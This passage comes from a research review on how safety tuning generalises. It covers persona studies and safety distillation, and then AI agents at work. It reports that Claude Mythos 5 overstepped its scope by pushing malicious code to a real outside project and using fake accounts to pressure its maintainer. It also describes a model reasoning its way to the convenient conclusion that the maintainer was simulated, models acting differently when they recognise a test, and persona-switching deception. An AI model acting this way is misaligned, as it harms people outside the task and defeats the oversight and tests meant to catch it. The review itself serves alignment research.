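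The advantage on dilemmas appeared when the fine-tuning answers had the same reflective manner as the pretraining text, but not when they were ordinary answers to the same prompts. This fits the persona view, since a safer character in the base model should help only if tuning selects it. Matching style alone could produce the same pattern, but another test makes that explanation less likely. The researchers removed every fine-tuning example that cited a particular article of the constitution. The model with early reflections still cited the missing articles at 21% of the usual rate on average, whereas the ordinary model never did.

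Refusals depended on the tuning format more than values did. When the researchers changed the chat format at test time, refusals of harmful requests broke down in every model, while answers to questions about values hardly changed. Reflections near the end of pretraining had been enough to strengthen refusals, but refusals fell most in the models with reflections when the format changed.

Further training on 60,000 chemistry examples gave a similar split. All the models became worse on values, but those with early reflections remained better than the others. On one set of direct harmful requests, harmful output rose from about 2% to between 20% and 60%, and early reflections gave no clear protection. Replaying 3,000 safety examples brought the rate back to about 2% for every model.

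The models mostly kept their general abilities, apart from a small drop at the larger scale in the versions with reflections near the end. The researchers measured the models' values by the probabilities they assigned to listed answers, because models this small often hedge or refuse when they write freely.

### Moving pretrained safety into another model

If safety lasts because it was present throughout pretraining, a model that had ordinary pretraining should not be able to acquire it later. Shang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Can Native Safety Travel?* by training a student model, SmolLM2-1.7B, which had ordinary pretraining, to match a teacher, SafeLM-1.7B. Other researchers had pretrained the teacher on web text whose unsafe material had been rewritten as safer text, refusals or moral education. The student wrote continuations of prompts from the teacher's safety data,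 and training moved its next-token probabilities towards the teacher's. A second loss term preserved the student's ability to follow instructions.

The researchers then fine-tuned each model on school mathematics. The table shows the average harmful output on four sets of harmful requests and the average score on four ability tests taken before the mathematics training.

| Model | Before mathematics | After mathematics | Ability |
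|---|---|---|---|
| Safety-pretrained teacher, after safety tuning | 0.2% | 0.8% | 27.4% |
| Student, ordinary safety tuning | 2.6% | 14.2% | 48.0% |
| Student taught by a safety-tuned model | 1.8% | 15.8% | 48.1% |
| Student taught on the teacher's own text | 0.3% | 15.5% | 46.5% |
| Student taught on its own text | 0.2% | 5.2% | 48.2% |

The two controls show that the student needed both the safety-pretrained teacher and practice on its own continuations. All the students looked safe before the mathematics training, so an ordinary safety test at that point would have missed most of the difference between them.

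The teacher's apparent safety is harder to judge. It scored 26.6% on MMLU, where guessing gives 25%, and 21.1% on a common-sense test, where guessing gives 20%. A model this weak may also be bad at giving harmful help. This objection does not apply to the best student, which kept its ability and still lost much less safety than the student with ordinary safety tuning.

Transfer to other model families was weaker. After mathematics training, a Llama model with 8 billion parameters gave harmful output 11.9% of the time, compared with 16.7% after ordinary safety tuning. The benefit also disappeared when enough of the new data was unsafe. In a test on SmolLM2 with a different set of harmful questions, replacing 10% of the mathematics examples with unsafe ones raised harmful output to 51.0% for the distilled student and 57.4% for the ordinary one. At 20% or more, the two students were about equal,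 while the teacher remained much safer.

Elasticity could explain the teacher's resistance to further training, but not the student's. The student's pretraining was ordinary, so much of its resistance must have come from what it learned afterwards. The distillation prompts came from rewritten web text as well as dialogues, and training on this wider range of contexts may matter more than whether it happens during pretraining or later.

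### Does the persona cause the behaviour?

A LessWrong commenter argued that *the persona selection model* could have explained the opposite results equally well. Most people who write insecure code are careless, not malicious. If training on such code had produced a careless but kind model, the theory would have seemed to predict that too. One of the theory's proponents replied that the training examples look deliberately harmful, and that the opposite result in the bird-name experiment could hardly have supported the theory. The critic disagreed about the code but conceded that the bird-name experiment was a harder case for the objection.

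The theory's prediction depends on a tiny difference that nobody has measured. Suppose only 1% of people who write insecure code are malicious, but a malicious author is 1% more likely than a careless one to write each of 6,000 training examples. Together, the examples supply about 60 nats of evidence for malice, far more than the 4.6 needed to reach even odds. If a malicious author is instead 1% less likely to write each example, the probability of malice falls almost to zero. Strict updating would also make the choice of character almost certain, yet GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to only a fifth of ordinary questions after training on insecure code. Real fine-tuning seems to update much less decisively, or to leave several characters in use.

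Predictions made before the results are known would be better evidence. The dependence on matching fine-tuning in Minder and colleagues' experiment comes close to such a prediction, because they designed the training around the theory. At the smaller scale, models trained with third-person reflections also followed the constitution little better than models trained without reflections, even though the reflections concerned the same documents. This is easier to explain if the model learned whose values they were than if it only absorbed moral content.

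### Behaviour that belongs to no character

Reinforcement learning may create behaviour that no persona in the pretraining text had. Hubinger and colleagues describe two ways this could happen. Training could keep the part of the base model that predicts goal-directed people, strip away the rest of the prediction, and use what remains to choose actions. Training might also favour an agent with a simple goal if that agent is easier to represent than the complicated condition "whatever a helpful assistant would write here". They suggest that a KL penalty, or mixing in pretraining data, could help prevent the first.

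In *R²A*, Zhang, You and colleagues (2026) split a persona's effect into selection, which sets the persona for the current context, and realisation, which turns that persona into a complete response. On the strict conditioning view, tuning can change only selection. Reinforcement learning can change both, so a model might keep a familiar character and still acquire strategies that no author in its training text would use.

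The way a model selects between personas can produce unwanted behaviour that no persona intends. Marks and colleagues imagine a model with two personas: Alice, whose knowledge runs to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020. A developer trains the model to deny knowing about the 2024 Olympics. The model could learn a version of Alice who lies, or it could switch to Bob whenever the subject comes up. If it switches, the system as a whole deceives the user, but checking either persona for dishonesty would find nothing, because Bob doesn't know the answer and Alice never responds to the question.

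Reward hacking stayed narrow in Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS 120B, which also fits the idea that reinforcement learning can teach specific behaviours without changing a model's general character. Marks and colleagues have the impression that their theory did not become a worse guide to behaviour during 2025, when developers greatly increased post-training, but they expect that much more post-training could change this. None of the three studies of safer pretraining tested its models after large-scale reinforcement learning. Minder and colleagues list as an open problem whether the link between the assistant and its pretrained persona would survive such training.

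## Whether safe behaviour carries over to agents and teams of agents

Most of the experiments so far scored single replies. An agent works through a long task by calling software tools, reading the results and choosing its next step, sometimes hundreds of times. Much of its context soon consists of its own earlier actions, which look very little like a chat prompt. The best evidence about how current models behave in such tasks comes from an incident in July 2026 and from experiments with teams of agents.

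### An attack on someone outside the exercise

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested whether Claude Mythos 5, an Anthropic model, could retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. In the worst run, the model submitted malicious code to a software project outside the exercise and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer, a real person, into accepting it. AISI (2026) reports that no real-world harm resulted. Mythos 5 went beyond the intended scope in 9 of the 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). *Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack* (Arghire, 2026) reports that Anthropic judged the conduct severe.

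According to AISI's *Incident Report*, the institute deliberately allows internet access and switches off some safety filters to measure what models can do. Cyber Daily reports that AISI had also set up the tasks incorrectly, with no apparent solution, which pushed models towards more transgressive approaches. The rate of 9 in 43 therefore comes from agents that were stuck and had few restrictions, and it should be much lower in ordinary use.

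Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports a search of about 481 million of the company's own transcripts. The search identified four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems, all during cybersecurity evaluations. Only 9.2 million of the transcripts showed enough signs of internet access for a closer look, so four in 481 million is not a useful failure rate.

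### The right answer when asked, the wrong act during the task

Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, replayed the worst run from just before the model submitted the malicious code. On long tasks, software periodically replaces the model's history with a written summary, and the model continues from that. The researchers added up to 16 clarifications to the summary, including that the maintainer was a real person outside the exercise and that the model was on the live internet. They then either resumed the task for up to 50 turns, with simulated tools, or asked the model directly about its situation.

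With about four clarifications, Mythos 5 usually answered that the attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. But when the task resumed, it continued the attack in every run, even with all 16 clarifications. Adding a section that explicitly told it not to attack reduced the number of runs in which it continued to 3 in 25.

Six of the seven models in the main comparison often attacked in situations where, when asked, they said an attack would cause real harm. The seventh, Claude Opus 5.5, never attacked. The gap between answer and action depends partly on how the question is worded. When the researchers asked whether the maintainer was real, only Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 showed a clear gap.

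The two cases differ in more than the form of the request. Even the fully clarified summary recorded an attack already under way and listed further steps against the maintainer as the plan. The resumed agent had to abandon that plan to behave well, while the questioned model only had to describe it. Qi and colleagues found a similar weakness on a much smaller scale. A tuned model that refused harmful requests often continued a harmful answer someone else had begun.

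Järviniemi and colleagues think Mythos 5 engaged in motivated reasoning, meaning that it favoured conclusions that let it finish the task. They listed 15 kinds of invalid argument that models gave when asked whether the maintainer was real. In one, the model inferred that the maintainer was a planted AI agent because the project contained instructions for an AI coding assistant, although many human developers use such assistants. Mythos 5 gave invalid arguments more often than any other model tested, including less capable ones, and always for the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. Some of that one-sidedness is unsurprising because the maintainer was real, so a model that reached the correct conclusion had less need for bad arguments.

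In a second experiment, whose result is harder to explain away, the researchers asked Mythos 5 about the maintainer after every turn of the 25 runs with all 16 clarifications. As the attack went on, the model more often gave the convenient answer that the maintainer was simulated, although the evidence mostly pointed the other way. The researchers had Opus 5 judge whether the tool results in each run gave any evidence of a link between the maintainer and the exercise. It found evidence against a link in 18 runs, no evidence either way in six and evidence for one in a single run.

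### Starting an attack and continuing one

To find out how common the behaviour is, Järviniemi and colleagues also ran eight models through 100 simulated cybersecurity exercises. Each exercise began with a summary of failed attempts and named a target that the model was allowed to attack. The table shows how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to anyone other than that target, and the main reason in its written reasoning when it did not.

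| Model | Attempted delivery | Main reason for not proceeding |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
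| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

GPT-5.5 is one of two models with a rate of zero, but it mostly stopped because an attack looked too difficult. Its score is therefore weak evidence of restraint, and a more capable model with the same dispositions might score worse. OpenAI's newer models did score worse. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports a higher rate of unsanctioned activity for GPT-6 Astra than for GPT-5.6 Sol or GPT-5.5. The rate fell in Anthropic's models released after Mythos 5.

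GPT-5.5, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 rarely attempted delivery in these exercises, yet all three often continued the attack in the replays. The two measures differ because the replays also counted preparations for an attack, but the contrast still suggests that tuning had made these models much less likely to start an attack than to continue one.

Ordinary safety tests did not predict these results. Before release, Anthropic rated Mythos 5 roughly comparable to Opus 4.8 in tests of its behaviour, but in AISI's exercises Mythos 5 attempted delivery 60% of the time and Opus 4.8 only 8%. The true gap may be smaller, because Opus 4.8 ran out of context in 153 of its 200 runs. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1 raises the assessed risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low", and cites the recent incidents.

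### Models that recognise the test

A model may behave differently if it works out that it is in a test, which can bias the results in either direction. It may attack more freely than it would in reality if it thinks the outside world is simulated, or hold back if it thinks someone is testing its alignment.

In 89% of runs, GPT-6 Astra's reasoning described its tool results as fabricated, compared with 24% for GPT-5.6 Sol and under 10% for the others. Its 32% rate may therefore be higher than it would be on a real network. But models can also mistake real situations for simulations. Mythos 5 described a real person as simulated, and Järviniemi and colleagues cite an OpenAI figure of 0.76% for how often a model showed such suspicions during real internal use. They recommend treating misconduct as evidence of an alignment failure even when the model has described the situation as unreal.

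The opposite bias affects Anthropic's newer models. Mythos 5's outputs raised the possibility of an alignment test in only 2% of runs, while its successors' outputs did so much more often. The successors' lower attack rates could come from better values, better detection of tests, or both. AISI says it can't tell which, and XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic disagree about the cause.

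Opus 5.5 attempted no deliveries in 300 runs. If the runs were independent, a true rate above about 1% would be unlikely. But suppose the model recognised that it was being tested in 270 of those runs. Only the other 30 would then be evidence of how it behaves when it believes the stakes are real, and no failures in 30 runs is compatible with a true rate of nearly 10%.

Developers could narrow this range by measuring how recognising a test changes a model's behaviour. Anthropic uses interpretability tools to look for signs inside the model that awareness of a test shaped a choice. It found them in 43% of audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, compared with 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 36% for Opus 5.5. cheema (2026) objects in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that the company gives little or no estimate of the effect's size or even its direction.

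### Teams that lose track of safety

Mythos 5 did more than its task allowed, but agents in teams can also fail by doing only what their own part of a task requires. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams built from the same model, using five Claude models. Each team had one manager and eight programmers. The manager gave the programmers separate parts of the work, and the programmers could not contact each other.

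In the first task, the agents built a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis. It had to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient or less. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500, and 28 of the 100 test patients had sepsis. Catching 95% of them means treating at least 27 patients, which brings the average cost to at least $1,445 per patient, so the agents had to choose between the two goals. In the second task, they built a news recommender that had to attract views while avoiding misinformation, and again they could not meet both targets.

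The baseline was a single agent with the same task. The researchers also ran a single agent with two extra sentences about its responsibility for safety, to check whether a remedy did more than remind the agents of that responsibility. The table shows how many percentage points the team scored below the baseline on the share of sepsis cases caught and the share of recommended articles that were not misinformation.

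| Model | Sepsis | News |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 59 | 3 |
| Opus 4.7 | 36 | 17 |
| Opus 4.6 | 35 | 12 |
| Opus 4.1 | 5 | 15 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 1 | 14 |

A gap of 59 points means the team's program missed about 16 more of the 28 sepsis patients. Anthropic had called Mythos Preview its best-aligned model to date (quoted in *excerpts and notes on mythos model card*), yet the model had the largest gap on one task and the smallest on the other. A good result for a single agent, or for a team on a different task, evidently does not reliably predict how a team will behave.

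Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility. Agents in teams were less likely to run the finished program on real data, so they noticed dangerous errors less often. They were also less likely to fix the errors they noticed. Across the five models, single agents scored 24 points higher than teams on sepsis. Adjusting for testing, noticing and fixing reduced the gap to 4 points, so these behaviours accounted for 84% of it. On the news task they accounted for only 16%, which was not statistically significant.

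The 84% figure is less certain than the gap itself. The researchers assigned agents to work alone or in teams, but they only observed which agents tested and fixed the program. The model that labelled these behaviours also had access to each run's final score, which may have biased its labels, although it had to support each label with a quotation.

Having agents review each other's work did not reliably help, even when the reviewers were told to look for safety problems. Adding a group chat did not reliably help either. The most reliable remedy combined a written safety specification from the manager with a designated safety lead, a programmer with the authority to change any part of the system. This brought teams up to the single-agent level on sepsis and within a few points of it on news, except with Opus 4.6, where a gap of 8 points remained on news. The specification seems to have worked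 by making the agents more cautious, since it did not make them test more.

A third task, writing consulting proposals, produced a clear gap between teams and single agents for Opus 4.1, and smaller or less consistent gaps for newer models. Adding an independent ethics lead raised Opus 4.1's teams above the single-agent baseline. All these results come from Claude models, so they may not hold for other developers' systems.

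### Gaps in training, or the wrong values

Neither the incident nor the team results look much like reversion to the base model. A base model would be unlikely to pursue one plan through dozens of tool calls, or to divide a program into eight parts and finish them. This competence probably comes from later training, including reinforcement learning on long tasks. We can less easily tell whether safety tuning did not extend to these situations, or did extend to them but taught the wrong behaviour. Developers do not publish their tuning prompts, so outsiders cannot check whether a given task lay inside the aligned region.

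One possible explanation is that the training had gaps. The models usually judged correctly when asked, so they had the relevant knowledge, and small changes often got them to act on it. An explicit prohibition cut Mythos 5's attacks from every run to 3 in 25, and naming a safety lead closed most of the sepsis gap. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that alignment training may generalise less well to long, difficult tasks than to direct questions. If so, the remedy is more training on long tasks and teamwork, much as training on examples of recovery taught a chat model to stop partway through a harmful answer.

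The other reading is that tuning never instilled the intended values. On this view, a model that can identify an act as harmful to someone, and then does it, has learned to give good answers about harm without learning to avoid it. The strongest evidence is that Mythos 5's stated beliefs drifted towards whatever allowed the attack to continue, whereas a lack of relevant examples alone should produce errors both for and against continuing. Järviniemi and colleagues hypothesise that training favoured reasoning towards convenient conclusions when these helped to complete the task, though they had no access to the training process. The team results could have a similar origin, because an agent that aims mainly to finish its assigned part has little reason to check the whole.

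In terms of exponential reweighting, the problem is in the prompt distribution D on the first reading and in the reward r on the second. The generalisation bounds for RLHF also treat coverage and reward error as separate factors. If D is too narrow, adding long tasks should help. But if r is high for completed tasks and cannot distinguish false excuses from true ones, adding more long tasks under the same reward would strengthen the habit.

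The evidence for a faulty reward is stronger for Mythos 5 than for the teams, whose members often had no instruction to look beyond their own part. But the Mythos 5 replays began partway through an attack, so a learned tendency to continue a plan could explain some of the drift. A developer could test the two explanations by adding long tasks from one field to the training data, keeping the reward fixed, and measuring behaviour in another field on tasks the model does not recognise as tests. Only the developers have the training data and reward functions this experiment needs.
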